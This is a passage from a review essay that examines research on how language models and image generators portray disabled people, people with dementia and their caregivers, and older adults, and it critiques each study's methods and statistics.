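Praise for an everyday task implies low expectations of the person doing it. In one of the GPT-4o stories that Smith, Chilton and Bragg used, a blind woman named Emily makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". A third of the participants in their second study marked the line as ableist, citing excessive praise and infantilization. The researchers suggest giving Emily a feeling such as calm or anticipation instead. But two thirds of the participants did not mark the line, so a single reader, human or machine, can't settle whether a sentence like this is ableist.

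The pattern had appeared two years earlier in generated biographies. Wu and Ebling (2024), in *Investigating Ableism in LLMs through Multi-turn Conversation*, took 100 one-sentence biographies from Wikipedia, changed the names and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini expand each to five sentences. They then told the model that they had forgotten an important detail, for example that the person was deaf, and asked it to include this. They did this for five kinds of disability and looked for words that distinguished the revised biographies. These words included "despite" and "resilience" for all five kinds and both models.

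Some of that emphasis came from the request, in which Wu and Ebling called the disability important, but they never mentioned overcoming anything. Sentiment scores were slightly higher for disabled people in several categories, though the biographies were so positive overall that the scores had little room to rise.

One of the invented names was Nikita Patel, a sociologist, philosopher, critic and poet. When told that she had an intellectual disability, the model kept her career and her "insightful contributions" but added that she had faced "unique challenges". The original biography had already established her abilities. Apparently nothing had done so for the characters in the Special Olympics stories, and the models tended to add supervision. Models may portray disabled people as competent, if somewhat surprisingly so, when the prompt states their competence, and as needing help when it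 doesn't. This is only a guess, since the two studies used partly different models, but adding a job and an address to the story prompts would be an easy test.

### Generated posts and real ones

*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared generated text with what disabled people write about themselves. The generated text came from GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral's open-weight Mixtral-8x7B, all from 2023 or 2024. The prompt was "Imagine you are [PERSON]. Write a post on social media introducing yourself and [ACTIVITY]." The person had autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression or simply "a disability", and the six activities included sharing the day's emotions and asking the community a question. Each model wrote ten posts for each combination, 360 in total, and another 360 as just "a person".

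The researchers collected the real posts from six Reddit forums, including r/blind and r/disability. They kept about 1,250 first-person posts by people who mentioned their own disability, after three people had checked the selection.

Between 96% and nearly 100% of the posts each model wrote as a disabled person were positive, according to VADER, a program that scores sentiment from a word list and adjusts for things like negation. On Reddit, 53% of posts were negative. A second program found signs of depression in 47% of the Reddit posts, with 20% rated severe. It found none in GPT-4o-mini's posts, one case in Mixtral's and moderate signs in 4% of Gemini's.

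That last figure means 15 of Gemini's 360 posts. *Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, noted that these signs appeared only when a model was writing as a person with depression. Each model wrote 60 such posts, so the signs appeared in a quarter of Gemini's and none of GPT-4o-mini's.

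The Reddit forum for depression doesn't explain the contrast. Even if all 204 posts taken from it showed signs of depression, at least 36% of the posts from the other five forums must have too.

To find out which words set the generated posts apart, Bombieri and colleagues used the same method as Wu and Ebling. Leaving out a correction for rare words, the score for a word that occurs *a* times in *A* words of one set and *b* times in *B* words of the other is

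$$z=\frac{\ln\frac{a}{A-a}-\ln\frac{b}{B-b}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}}}$$

If "proud" appeared 90 times in 10,000 generated words and 30 times in 10,000 real ones, its *z* score would be about 5.2. The researchers kept words with scores above 1.96. Because they tested thousands of words, only scores well above that threshold are strong evidence of a difference.

The highest-scoring words in the generated posts included "community" (17.1), "challenges" (14.1) and "inclusion" (10.7). "Alex" scored 14.2, apparently because the models repeatedly generated a person with that name. Words that distinguished the Reddit posts included "job" (10.2), "pain" (9.1), "doctor" (6.9) and "money" (6.0).

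The models used "challenges," "barriers" and "frustration" more than the real writers did, but they wrote about hardship only in vague terms. The researchers describe a story arc in the generated text from challenge through growth to acceptance. For example, Gemini listed an autistic person's trouble with noise and bright lights and then wrote, "My autism gives me unique perspectives and talents." Reddit users wrote about surgery, insurance and being tired, often with no resolution.

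Bombieri and colleagues don't discuss another difference in the word lists that matters for care roles. "She", "he", "told" and "mom" are typical of the Reddit posts, while "everyone", "our" and "together" are typical of the generated ones. Real disabled people seem to write about particular people who help them, fail them or refuse them something. The models gave their narrators a supportive community but didn't describe what any particular person in it did.

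Genre probably explains some of the contrast. The prompt asked for an introduction, and people are usually cheerful when they introduce themselves. "Hello", "name" and "introduce" all scored above 10 for the generated text. People often come to Reddit forums because something has gone wrong, and "advice" and "vent" are typical words there. A fairer test would have used only Reddit posts that were introductions, or asked the models to write to r/disability about a bad week.

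### Idealization and overcompensation

Bombieri and colleagues describe two ways flattering text can mislead. In positive idealization, a writer gives a group only admirable traits, such as strength or grace, which erases the differences between its members. In overcompensation, a model avoids negative bias to the point of producing unrealistic praise.

The evidence that the models idealized disabled people is good, with the caveat about genre, but they also idealized the narrators of posts they wrote as just "a person". Almost all of those posts were positive. Their narrators went hiking, drank espresso and had what Gemini called a "perfect ending to a perfect day". The words "gratitude", "passionate" and "inspire" were more typical of these posts than of the ones about disability.

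On the emotion measure, posts by disabled narrators scored lower on joy and higher on sadness than posts by "a person" in all three models. If overcompensation were the main cause, the disabled narrators' posts should have been the more positive ones. But "disability", "blindness" and "palsy" are all on the word list behind this measure, so, as in Korpan's study, the names of conditions may account for some of the difference and hide some overcompensation.

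The kind of praise does seem specific to disability. The words "proud", "strength" and "victory" were typical of the disabled narrators, as were "struggle" and "battle". Their posts told a story of growth, while posts by "a person" usually just recounted a nice day.

The researchers also conclude that the models linked careers and entertainment more with nondisabled people, but the evidence for this is weaker. "Career" scored only 2.3. Two of the three highest-scoring words in the work category were "status" and "relevant", and "status" probably came from the prompt, since one of the activities for "a person" was to share experiences "related to your status".

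### Does training against offensive text cause it?

Bombieri and colleagues think the idealization "likely stems from" training meant to reduce offensive or harmful output, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training pushes the first model toward answers the second scores highly. If people mark down bleak text about disability, the model should learn to avoid it. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

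There is decent evidence that such training makes text more positive in general. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that it raised sentiment toward all the races and religions they tested. They found it harder to say whether bias between groups had changed. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) compared a model before and after this kind of training by having it invent customers and their product reviews. Before, sentiment ranged from −0.75 to 0.97. Afterwards nearly every review scored close to 1, and nearly every customer was a woman. (The reviews were also four times as long, which pushes many sentiment scores toward the extremes.)

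The evidence on how safety training affects portrayals of disability is indirect. Li, Kamaraj and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 wrote more positively than GPT-3.5 in response to prompts that combined disability with gender and social class, but the two models differ in much more than their safety training. A direct test would give the same disability prompts to one model before and after safety training, and none of these studies did this.

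The product reviews suggest that the trained model had learned that people like pleasant text, rather than only to avoid offending minorities. It avoided bad reviews even though a bad product review insults no vulnerable group. If it had learned only to avoid offending minorities, it would have been overly positive mainly about them. The studies found something closer to an overly positive tone about products, hikers and blind people alike.

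The special themes of struggle and victory may instead come from the original training data. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) argues that a model speaking as a member of a group tends to reproduce what outsiders think of that group, partly because text that names an identity may be written by either members or outsiders. GPT-4o-mini introduced itself as "a proud member of the blind community". A charity running an awareness campaign might use that phrase, but someone posting on r/blind has little reason to.

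### Whether the two findings conflict

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Bombieri and colleagues did not include intellectual disability among the conditions they tested. Their narrators also spoke for themselves, and a person who decides to introduce himself online is already exercising some independence, while in a story told by someone else, other characters can make his decisions for him.

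A story can score high on more than one of these measures. A sentiment program would score this invented sentence as happy: "Thanks to his patient coach, Sam bagged the groceries all by himself, and everyone cheered." A reader looking for dependence would notice the coach, "all by himself" and the cheering over groceries. Coffey and colleagues found both inspiration and dependence in the same body of stories. The stereotype content model predicts this mix of warmth and low competence for groups that people pity, including older people.

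Other research suggests that a pleasant tone can coexist with an older stereotype. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can pass direct tests of bias and still make biased associations. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) cites earlier work on a "bias paradox" in ChatGPT, which praised diversity but framed autism as a deficit. So the two findings probably reflect the same stereotype, learned from human writing, and the cheerfulness in the posts probably comes largely from later training.

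Special Olympics thinks the stories contain too much need, while Bombieri and colleagues think the posts contain too little hardship, so a developer who tried to fix one problem could make the other worse. But people can face hardship without being helpless. The words typical of the Reddit posts include "angry" and "hate", and also "quit", "apply" and "lawyer". Many of these writers are struggling, but they are also leaving jobs, filling in forms and perhaps getting legal advice. Both sets of generated texts seem to include too few disabled people who are both competent and fed up. Training models to write more positively about disability wouldn't add them, and would only make Emily's story put more emphasis on her pride in her coffee.

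## Fictional characters with dementia and the people who care for them

The disabled narrators in Bombieri and colleagues' study were nearly always cheerful, but fiction about dementia that an AI writing tool produced in October 2023 was closer to horror. Dementia is a set of symptoms, including failing memory and reasoning, caused by Alzheimer's disease and similar conditions. Putland, Chikodzore-Paterson and Brookes (2025), in *We No Longer Recognized Her as a Human Being*, analyzed 52 generated descriptions of people with dementia and found characters who rot, stare with empty eyes and disgust whoever sees them. As they acknowledge, AI had advanced by the time the article came out, so it is best read as a record of what one early tool wrote.

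### Four prompts and a tool for novelists

The tool was Sudowrite, which helps authors write fiction. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, according to Lancaster University's *Eyes, gaze and vision* (2024), a blog post about the project. Its "describe" function takes a phrase from the user and returns descriptive prose under six headings: sight, sound, touch, taste, smell and metaphor. Putland and colleagues entered each of these prompts 13 times:

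- "I am a man with dementia"
- "I am a woman with dementia"
- "I saw a man with dementia"
- "I saw a woman with dementia"

The answers came to 22,638 words, or about 435 per text. The researchers kept the prompts to six words to avoid steering Sudowrite, although it works better with longer ones.

The six headings may have steered Sudowrite toward disgust anyway. They required a smell and a taste every time, and novelists seldom mention how a stranger smells unless the smell is bad. Many of the most repellent lines that Putland and colleagues quote are about smell, but they don't break their results down by heading. They also used no comparison prompts, such as "I saw a woman" or "I saw a woman with arthritis", so nobody can tell how much of the disgust came from the word "dementia" and how much from the tool.

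### How the researchers read the texts

They used critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that looks for how language supports unequal power between groups. A "discourse" here is a set of images, metaphors and statements that together give one version of events. The analyst asks who acts in a sentence, who is acted on, and what qualities and relationships the writer gives each.

One Sudowrite text says that dementia "steals the memory", which presents the disease as acting on a passive man. Ruth is just as passive in the second description of her, where "Every morning a devoted aide washes and dresses her". A single sentence of this kind is weak evidence, since aides do wash people. The analyst therefore looks for recurring patterns and compares them with what earlier researchers found in human writing.

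The method has the openly political aim of exposing language that helps maintain inequality, so the coders were looking for stigma from the start. Putland coded the first 40 texts alone, marking passages and grouping them into themes. Putland then coded 12 new texts, found no new themes and concluded that further texts would add little. Chikodzore-Paterson coded the same 12 separately, and the two discussed where they differed.

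Only 12 of the 52 texts had two independent readings at this stage, and the article gives no rate of agreement for them. Finding no new themes in the last dozen texts is decent evidence that the themes recur, but it doesn't show that a second reader would get the same counts.

### What the descriptions contained

| Feature | Texts out of 52 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frailty or old age | 32 | 62% |
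| Memory loss | 27 | 52% |
| Decay or death | 24 | 46% |
| Lost control of the body, such as incontinence or drooling | 23 | 44% |
| Loss of self | 19 | 37% |
| A foggy, dark or colorless world | 19 | 37% |
| Likeness to a child | 10 | 19% |

Memory loss is the best-known symptom of dementia, yet it appeared in only three more texts than decay or death did. Because the sample was only 52, Sudowrite's long-run rate for decay and death could have been anywhere from about 33% to 60%, though even 33% would be very high for descriptions of living people.

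Several of the other rows are weaker evidence of stereotyping. Memory loss is part of the condition, and incontinence is common late in dementia. Old age is usually accurate too, since only about 9% of cases begin before 65, according to a figure cited by Putland and colleagues. Putland and colleagues' stronger objection is that Sudowrite wrote almost entirely about the late stage. People with a recent diagnosis, who may need little more than reminders, hardly appear.

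The fog image is harder to judge because people with dementia also use it. Lancaster University quotes Keith Oliver, who has dementia and compares his bad days to living in a fog. He says he has more good days than bad, and that the sun shines on the good ones. Sudowrite's narrators also lived in a fog, but they had very few good days.

### Dementia as a living death

The study's strongest evidence concerns death and loss of self. Human writers have long portrayed dementia as a "living death", in which the person has gone and only the body remains. Sudowrite repeated this image many times, describing one man as "a shell of his former self" and comparing a woman's eyes to empty windows and to a doll's. The article's title comes from a narrator's remark about another woman with dementia.

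The image of a person with dementia as a body with nobody left inside does more damage to a care recipient than ordinary paternalism does. A paternalistic caregiver overrides someone's wishes but usually believes that the person has interests to protect. A caregiver who believed that nobody was left would assume the person had no wishes, and so would have no reason to look for any.

These characters also don't fit the usual stereotype of older people as warm but not competent. The stereotype content model predicts contempt for groups seen as neither, and observers in the Sudowrite texts gag, feel their skin crawl or refuse to hold the person's hand. There were exceptions, including a text in which a woman's eyes light up and she reaches out to shake the narrator's hand. Ruth does less than this in the description with the devoted aide.

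The "I am" prompts produced some descriptions of inner life, mostly of pain, fear or shame. They also produced a contradiction, because a narrator who can describe "my own body rotting from the inside out" plainly still has a self.

### Did Sudowrite exaggerate what people write?

In a later chapter on the same texts, *‘No fragrance of life, no essence of humanity’*, Putland, Chikodzore-Paterson and Brookes (2026) argue that Sudowrite amplified the human stereotype. Human writers who compare people with dementia to zombies tend to mean that they no longer recognize anyone, or that they shuffle and look unkempt. Sudowrite described death in physical terms, using "rot" and "rotting" 26 times and referring to vomit or sickness nine times.

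Twenty-six references to rot in 22,638 words is a lot, about one for every two texts, though a handful of texts could contain most of them. But the researchers had no human-written texts of their own for comparison and relied on published studies of newspapers, books and health campaigns. The language model had to fill in a heading for smell, which journalists don't have to do. A fairer test would have asked novelists to complete the same six headings for the same four prompts.

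Human writing about dementia can also be very bleak. Lancaster University points to a controversial advertisement by the Alzheimer's Society, a British charity, which told viewers that with dementia "You die again, and again, and again". People who don't have dementia tell most of the stories. *Reliable Narrators of Experience*, an article on dementia narratives, describes two dominant plots: the "long goodbye", and the person who has become a stranger to themselves and their family. A model trained on such stories would have far more examples of how dementia looks to grieving relatives than of how it feels to have it.

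The researchers also had to decide how to handle nonsense in the texts. They left out passages such as one containing the phrase "the leash in a comet's beard" and one in which a man tastes bile and then says that he tastes like a rotten egg and "a wicked witch". They kept a passage in which a man with a sword announces that he has come to kill the narrator, because weapons appeared in other texts too.

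Looking for repetition is sensible, but it favors patterns the reader has already noticed. A reader who has noticed a pattern of decay will discard nonsense about comets but may count nonsense about decay as another example. Something similar happened with the passage about the witch. The 2025 article dismissed it, but in the chapter Putland and colleagues observe that parts of it fit their pattern of sickness, disgust and decay. They don't report how much text they excluded, so the effect on the counts is unknown.

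### Comparisons with children

Ten texts likened the character to a child. One described a woman as "a child stuck in a nameless woman's body", and in another a woman eats her dinner "like a good girl". Putland and colleagues object that an adult with dementia, unlike a child, has a lifetime of tastes, habits and relationships behind her. *RubRIX* (2026), a checklist for chatbot advice to caregivers, gives "like a child" as an example of stigma.

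The researchers counted 12 infantilizing instances for women and 7 for men, and 4 of those 7 only compared a man's skin to a baby's. They conclude that Sudowrite infantilized women more, but the counts are too small to show this on their own. If each of the 19 instances had been equally likely to concern a man or a woman, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36% of the time. Some instances probably came from the same text, which weakens the evidence further. The examples themselves are more persuasive, since the researchers found no man who behaved "like a good boy".

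### Wives and daughters do the work

Caregivers appear in the background of many of these descriptions. Some are called "nurses" or "the caregiver", with no stated gender. Where Sudowrite gave a gender, the people doing practical care were always wives or daughters. A wife feeds her husband with a spoon and whispers to him. A daughter rubs lotion into her mother's hands, and another gives her mother sleeping pills at night.

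About two thirds of unpaid dementia caregivers in the UK are women, according to figures cited by Putland and colleagues. They don't report how many caregivers in the texts had a stated gender, but they quote only four passages in which a wife or daughter looks after someone. If a third of those caregivers were men, four picked at random would all be women about one time in five, so the absence of men could be partly chance.

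Some of the husbands in Sudowrite's stories are at home with their wives, but none helps his wife dress. One watches his wife get dressed each morning and evening. Another dislikes his wife walking around half-naked, so she wears a bathrobe over her nightgown. A third is missing when his wife asks for him. The kindest thing any husband does is let his wife touch his hands, which she calls her only connection to the real world.

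Real husbands do help with care. *It changes your mind*, an article on gender and dementia, cites research in which husbands as well as wives helped their spouses with clothes, grooming and personal care. The family members interviewed for *Negotiating the caring role and carer identity over time* included husbands aged 84 and 85. They fit the English figures on caregiving by men in their late eighties, though they are not a representative sample. The fictional daughters who look after many of the mothers are realistic, though, since women tend to outlive their husbands.

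Work was also divided by gender. No woman in the texts had a profession, past or present, whether she had dementia or cared for someone who did. One man with dementia pictured himself as a successful businessman in a suit and tie. A past profession is one of the easiest ways for a writer to suggest that a character with dementia was once competent, and none of the women were given one. Because the wives and daughters who provided care had no jobs either, the texts left out a burden of family care, which is having to cut working hours or give up a job.

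Characters with dementia and their caregivers were often hostile to each other. Characters with dementia scratched, spat at or hit the people helping them, and one man asked why his daughter was slapping his face. Only men had weapons. Aggression is a real difficulty in dementia care, and leaving it out of stories would not help caregivers. But a person who hits out during a wash may be frightened, in pain or trying to refuse, and a description that gives only "madness in his eyes" does not help a caregiver understand the cause or decide how to respond.

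### Images of dementia, with and without a comparison group

For the other half of the 2026 chapter, Putland and colleagues gave the single word "dementia" to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, in March 2023 and collected 171 images. Of the 130 that showed people, 107 showed one person alone, usually looking away or with their eyes closed. Nearly all the people looked white and at least 70 years old. A third of the images were in greyscale, and some showed a bare tree in place of a brain, which the researchers connect with winter and death.

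Some of these interpretations are unconvincing. The prompt named a condition but not a person, so pictures of brains were a reasonable response. The researchers acknowledge that their interpretations are partly subjective and that people with experience of dementia may see the images differently.

A better-controlled study supports part of the finding. Osinga, Jintaganon and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in an artificial intelligence image-generator's depictions of healthy aging and Alzheimer's*, generated 1,056 portraits with DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6. Some prompts mentioned dementia or Alzheimer's disease, others only an older person, and others just a person, man or woman. Four researchers rated the faces without knowing which tool or prompt had produced them, and agreed 82% of the time.

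| Share of faces showing a negative emotion | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia prompts | 34.2% | 23.2% |
| Older-person prompts | 4.7% | 12.8% |
| Prompts with neither | 3.1% | 7.5% |

Age doesn't explain the DALL-E 3 result, because the older people it depicted without dementia were hardly ever unhappy. (The group sizes implied by the percentages don't quite match the numbers of images listed for each prompt, but the difference in unhappiness between the groups is far too large for this mismatch to explain.) DALL-E 3 also gave people with dementia happy faces more often than people in general, 18.7% against 12.4%, so it seems to have associated dementia with visible emotion, both happy and unhappy.

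The wording of the prompt may also matter. "Living with dementia" seemed to produce fewer unhappy faces than "with dementia", although Osinga and colleagues did not test this difference statistically. They advise users to especially avoid "man with dementia" and "woman with dementia". Putland and colleagues had chosen that wording for Sudowrite because they considered it neutral.

### Whether current models still write this way

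Nobody appears to have given the four Sudowrite prompts to a current model. The 2026 chapter reuses the texts from 2023, so it is not evidence about models in 2026. Newer models do not necessarily produce kinder portrayals. The chapter cites Elizabeth Spencer and Tristan Spencer, who compared DALL-E images from March and September 2024 and found the later scenes darker, lonelier and colder, though they gave few details of their method.

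Still, rotting characters are probably much rarer now. Developers have trained chatbots heavily to write pleasant text, and recent stories about old age are gentle by comparison. For *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) collected 594 stories from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, a third of them about older adults. The stories about older adults often ended well but dwelt on loss, and in about 55% of them a younger character helped the older one. None of the prompts mentioned dementia. If mentioning it now has a similar effect to mentioning old age, a current model would be more likely to write about a sweet, bewildered widow than a rotting character.

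The closest test with dementia in the prompt comes from a training tool. In *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living*, Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini play a person with Alzheimer's disease who needs help with tasks such as taking medicine or brushing teeth. Fourteen people with expertise in dementia care, mostly researchers and clinicians, played the caregiver and rated 112 of the model's replies for realism. The average rating stayed between about 3.5 and 4 out of 5.

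This can't show what GPT-5-mini would write by default, because the prompt spelled out the symptoms and degree of dependence for each stage. The experts' complaints are still informative. Of their comments on 20 replies, nine concerned the task itself, for example that a person in the middle stage would not plan several steps of a meal ahead, and five called the character too compliant. At least in this setting, the model tended to make people with dementia too capable and too agreeable, nearly the opposite of Sudowrite's error.

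Agreeableness is a problem in its own right for a tool meant to train caregivers. Gangaraju and colleagues suggest making their character hesitate and refuse more often to make it more realistic. Refusing is also one of the last ways a person with advanced dementia can make decisions, and a trainee whose simulated patient always takes the pills gets no practice in responding to refusal.

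## Older people in generated personality descriptions and stories

Most older people do not have dementia, and many need no help. Two studies examined what models write about older people when the prompt mentions neither illness nor care. Hong and Choi had GPT-4o describe personalities, so their findings concern traits that writers draw on when they create a care recipient, such as warmth and assertiveness. Sojib and colleagues collected whole stories, in which some characters help others and sometimes decide for them, so their findings relate more directly to care roles.

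### How a program scores warmth and competence

In February 2025, Hong and Choi gave GPT-4o the prompt "Describe the personality of a [AGE]-year-old person" 100 times for each age from 10 to 90, in steps of ten. They chose this wording after pilot tests because they wanted a neutral prompt that didn't invite biased answers. But age is a poor guide to personality, so the model had to either generalize about an age group or decline to answer. The 900 texts are therefore better evidence of which generalizations GPT-4o makes than of how readily it makes them.

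The scoring method comes from Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2022), in *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text*, who developed it to find human stereotypes on Twitter. Hong and Choi's version has three steps:

1. They put adjectives that psychologists had already labeled as warm, cold, competent or incompetent into template sentences, such as "These people are always friendly."
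2. A language model called RoBERTa turned each template sentence into an embedding of 1,024 numbers.
3. A regression found the weights that best predicted the labels from those numbers.

For a new sentence with embedding numbers *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>1024</sub>, the competence score is then

$$\text{competence}=b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\dots+b_{1024}x_{1024}$$

where each *b* is a weight. A separate set of weights gives warmth. Both scores run from −1 (cold or incompetent) to 1 (warm or competent). With over a thousand weights to set, an ordinary regression could easily fit accidents of the template sentences. Hong and Choi used partial least squares, which first condenses the 1,024 numbers into a few combinations that vary closely with the labels.

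Some of the templates contain two adjectives, as in "These people are always smart and friendly." The label for "smart" specifies competence but not warmth, and Fraser and colleagues found that the embeddings of warm sentences and competent sentences were negatively correlated. A program trained only on single adjectives might therefore give a sentence a lower competence score just because it was warm, which would introduce the stereotype of the warm but incompetent old person into the results. Pairing the two qualities reduces this risk but may not remove it.

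The scores also seem to mix competence with ambition. Hong and Choi's examples of low-competence sentences about people aged 60 and over include one about valuing relationships above possessions and career, and another about having learned not to take oneself too seriously. Neither describes someone who can't do things. One of the high-competence examples for ages 10 and 20 praises young people's energy. A description of a retired woman who cares more about her friends than about promotion could therefore score lower on competence, even if she runs the tenants' association.

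People find competence hard to judge too. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026), four to seven people rated how 1,633 sentences, mostly from social media, portrayed a particular person or group. Their agreement was 0.60 for trust, 0.50 for sociability and 0.30 for competence, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-4o chose the right one of seven competence labels 34% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have been right 24% of the time.

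Ayesh and colleagues did not test Hong and Choi's program, which had the easier task of comparing averages over thousands of sentences. Averaging cancels random errors, but not a consistent tendency to score contentment as incompetence.

### Able but not assertive

Competence scores were highest at age 30, averaging 0.402, stayed about level until 50, and fell steadily from 60. Warmth scores were lowest at 10 and 20, peaked at 40 with an average of 0.242, and then fell slightly. Hong and Choi summarize that GPT-4o described people aged 60 and over as warmer but less competent than younger people, though the older groups' warmth scores were higher than those of 10- and 20-year-olds but lower than those of 40-year-olds.

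The differences are also modest. Age accounts for only about 2% of the variation in competence scores and 4% in warmth scores across the roughly 13,600 sentences the program scored, according to estimates calculated from the published significance tests. Nearly all the variation is between sentences about people of the same age, because the texts mix praise with criticism.

Word counts give a clearer idea of what changed with age. Hong and Choi used a published dictionary that sorts words by the finer divisions of warmth and competence. These are the shares of all the words they counted:

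| Age | Sociable words | Words for ability | Words for lack of ability | Assertive words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 0.2% | 9.6% |
| 30 | 3.6% | 7.5% | under 0.1% | 7.0% |
| 50 | 4.0% | 10.7% | 0.1% | 6.1% |
| 70 | 4.5% | 9.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| 90 | 4.2% | 8.5% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

GPT-4o used more words for ability when describing 90-year-olds than 30-year-olds. It typically described older people as resilient and wise. Words for a lack of ability also became more common, from one occurrence at age 30 to 111 at age 90, but they remained rare. The large change was in assertive words, whose share fell by more than half between ages 50 and 90.

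This result is the most relevant to care, since a care recipient who never insists on anything is much like the Ruth who never complains. But Hong and Choi's texts describe traits in the abstract, with no aide or morning routine, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o would have portrayed a 90-year-old as choosing when to start the day.

The counts probably exaggerate the contrast between ages. Hong and Choi dropped any word that appeared at more than six of the nine ages, on the grounds that it was probably a stock phrase. If GPT-4o had called people of every age "confident", the word would have vanished from the table. Assertive words were also most common for 10-year-olds, who get to decide very little, so the category may include a good deal of eagerness and energy. (The high figure for sociable words at 10 comes partly from the word "play".)

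The pattern reappeared nine months later, and in a second company's model. For *A comparative study of age-related stereotypes between OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chat model* (2026), Hong and Choi gave the same prompt to both models in November 2025. Both portrayed people over 60 as less competent and less ambitious. GPT-4o called them "accepting" and "tolerant", but also "cautious" and "vulnerable". DeepSeek's model used fewer warm words for them and more words like "quiet". The models thus differed more in how warm they made older people seem than in how unambitious.

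*Intersectional stereotypes* found that Americans' top five stereotypes of old women were kind, slow, cranky, frail and weak. GPT-4o's version is milder. It also includes kindness, but has stubbornness in place of crankiness and adds wisdom.

### Did GPT-4o describe all old people alike?

Hong and Choi also compared the average embeddings for the nine ages. Those for ages 70, 80 and 90 were very similar to one another (0.73 to 0.90), while those for ages 30, 40 and 50 were much less similar (0.21 to 0.53). They conclude that GPT-4o homogenized older adults.

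The scores support a narrower conclusion. Hong and Choi compared the texts after using principal component analysis, which normally begins by subtracting the average of all the texts. After that step, a similarity of 0.90 means that the texts for two ages differed from the average in nearly the same direction, though they could still differ in many details. The scores also compare one age with another, so they don't measure whether the hundred descriptions of an 80-year-old resembled one another more than the hundred descriptions of a 30-year-old did.

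The scores show little difference between GPT-4o's portrayals of a 70-year-old and a 90-year-old. Personality may differ little between these ages, but the need for help rises steeply. A story about care that treats the two ages alike will make the younger characters too frail or the older ones too spry.

Generated text is also less varied than human text in general. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* found that GPT-4's answers on behalf of identity groups varied less than real members' answers. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, didn't solve this, because the text became incoherent before its meaning varied as much as that of human answers.

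### The missing caveats

Before scoring the texts, Hong and Choi deleted the first and last sentence of each, because most of these didn't describe a personality. Their example of a deleted sentence is a reminder that personality can vary widely regardless of age. The program therefore never scored the warning against generalizing in GPT-4o's answer.

Deleting the caveats was reasonable for comparing ages. If GPT-4o added the same caveat at every age, leaving it in would have pulled all nine averages closer together without changing their order. The deletion would distort the comparison only if caveats were more common at some ages than others, which is possible because a model trained to avoid ageism might add more of them for old people. Hong and Choi could check by counting the caveats at each age and rescoring the complete texts.

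The deletion matters more for claims about what users take away. A user who asks about 80-year-olds gets something like "everyone is different, but many older people become more cautious", which is weaker than "older people are cautious". Many of the sentences that the program did score also contain hedges such as "often", "may" or "some". The templates all use "always", so the program had no examples from which to learn the difference between "is always stubborn" and "might be stubborn". The finding is best understood as a tendency in GPT-4o's hedged generalizations. It would take an experiment with readers to find out whether a caveat in the last line undoes a stereotype in the middle.

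### Passing a test of ageism

GPT-4o looks much less ageist on a questionnaire. In *Geriatric Attitude of ChatGPT4.o and Its Evaluation by Social Workers*, Cheng and Vinge (2025) had it rate 16 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). It gave an average rating of 4.2 to positive statements, such as that most old people are pleasant to be with, and 1.8 to negative ones, such as that treating chronically ill old patients is hopeless. Both scores were better than those of the medical students and doctors in earlier studies.

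A model can reject negative statements about old people and still portray them as sweet and unassertive. *Age-Related Value Orientations in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ren and Song, 2024) measured hostile and benevolent ageism separately in six older models, including GPT-4. The models expressed less hostile ageism than human participants but about as much benevolent ageism.

Zhang, Ren and Song also found that the models portrayed older adults as high in both warmth and competence. This may be compatible with Hong and Choi's result, although the two appear to conflict. GPT-4o's descriptions in Hong and Choi's study were mostly positive on both scales at every age, so an older person could score well on competence but still lower than a 30-year-old.

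The form of the test matters too. *Examining Age-Bias and Stereotypes of Aging in LLMs* (Dewan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 on 1,648 questions from a standard bias test that pairs an older person with a younger one. The test has three fixed options (the older person, the younger person or "cannot be determined"), and the last is correct for the half of the questions that don't give enough information to answer. GPT-3.5 replied in free text instead, often at some length.

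It gave stereotyped answers to 411 of the 824 questions that lacked enough information to answer. Of these answers, 175 concerned technology, 104 memory, hearing or mobility, 73 resistance to change and 56 work. The technology answers portrayed the older person negatively 105 times and never portrayed the younger person negatively. The work answers never portrayed older people negatively and often made them managers or lawyers.

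One of the questions mentions only a school-aged man talking to an older man in a park, and asks who has trouble remembering things. GPT-3.5 chose the older man and described him struggling to find words while his young companion offered "gentle prompts and reassurances". A multiple-choice test would have recorded the wrong answer but missed the caregiver that GPT-3.5 had invented. In another answer, a pensioner who couldn't keep up with technology depended on grandchildren. These are the study's only findings directly about care roles, and Dewan and colleagues don't report how many answers added a helper.

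Dewan and colleagues found that a newer model did much better. Given the ambiguous questions again, GPT-3.5 picked one of the two people 49% of the time and GPT-4 did so 17% of the time. They also counted 22 answers from GPT-3.5 that passed the test by picking neither person but still alluded to a stereotype, for example by remarking that older adults may find it harder to keep up with change.

A model can pass such a test by learning to answer "can't tell", but when it writes a story, it has to assign tasks such as carrying the shopping to particular characters.

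### Who solves the problem in a story

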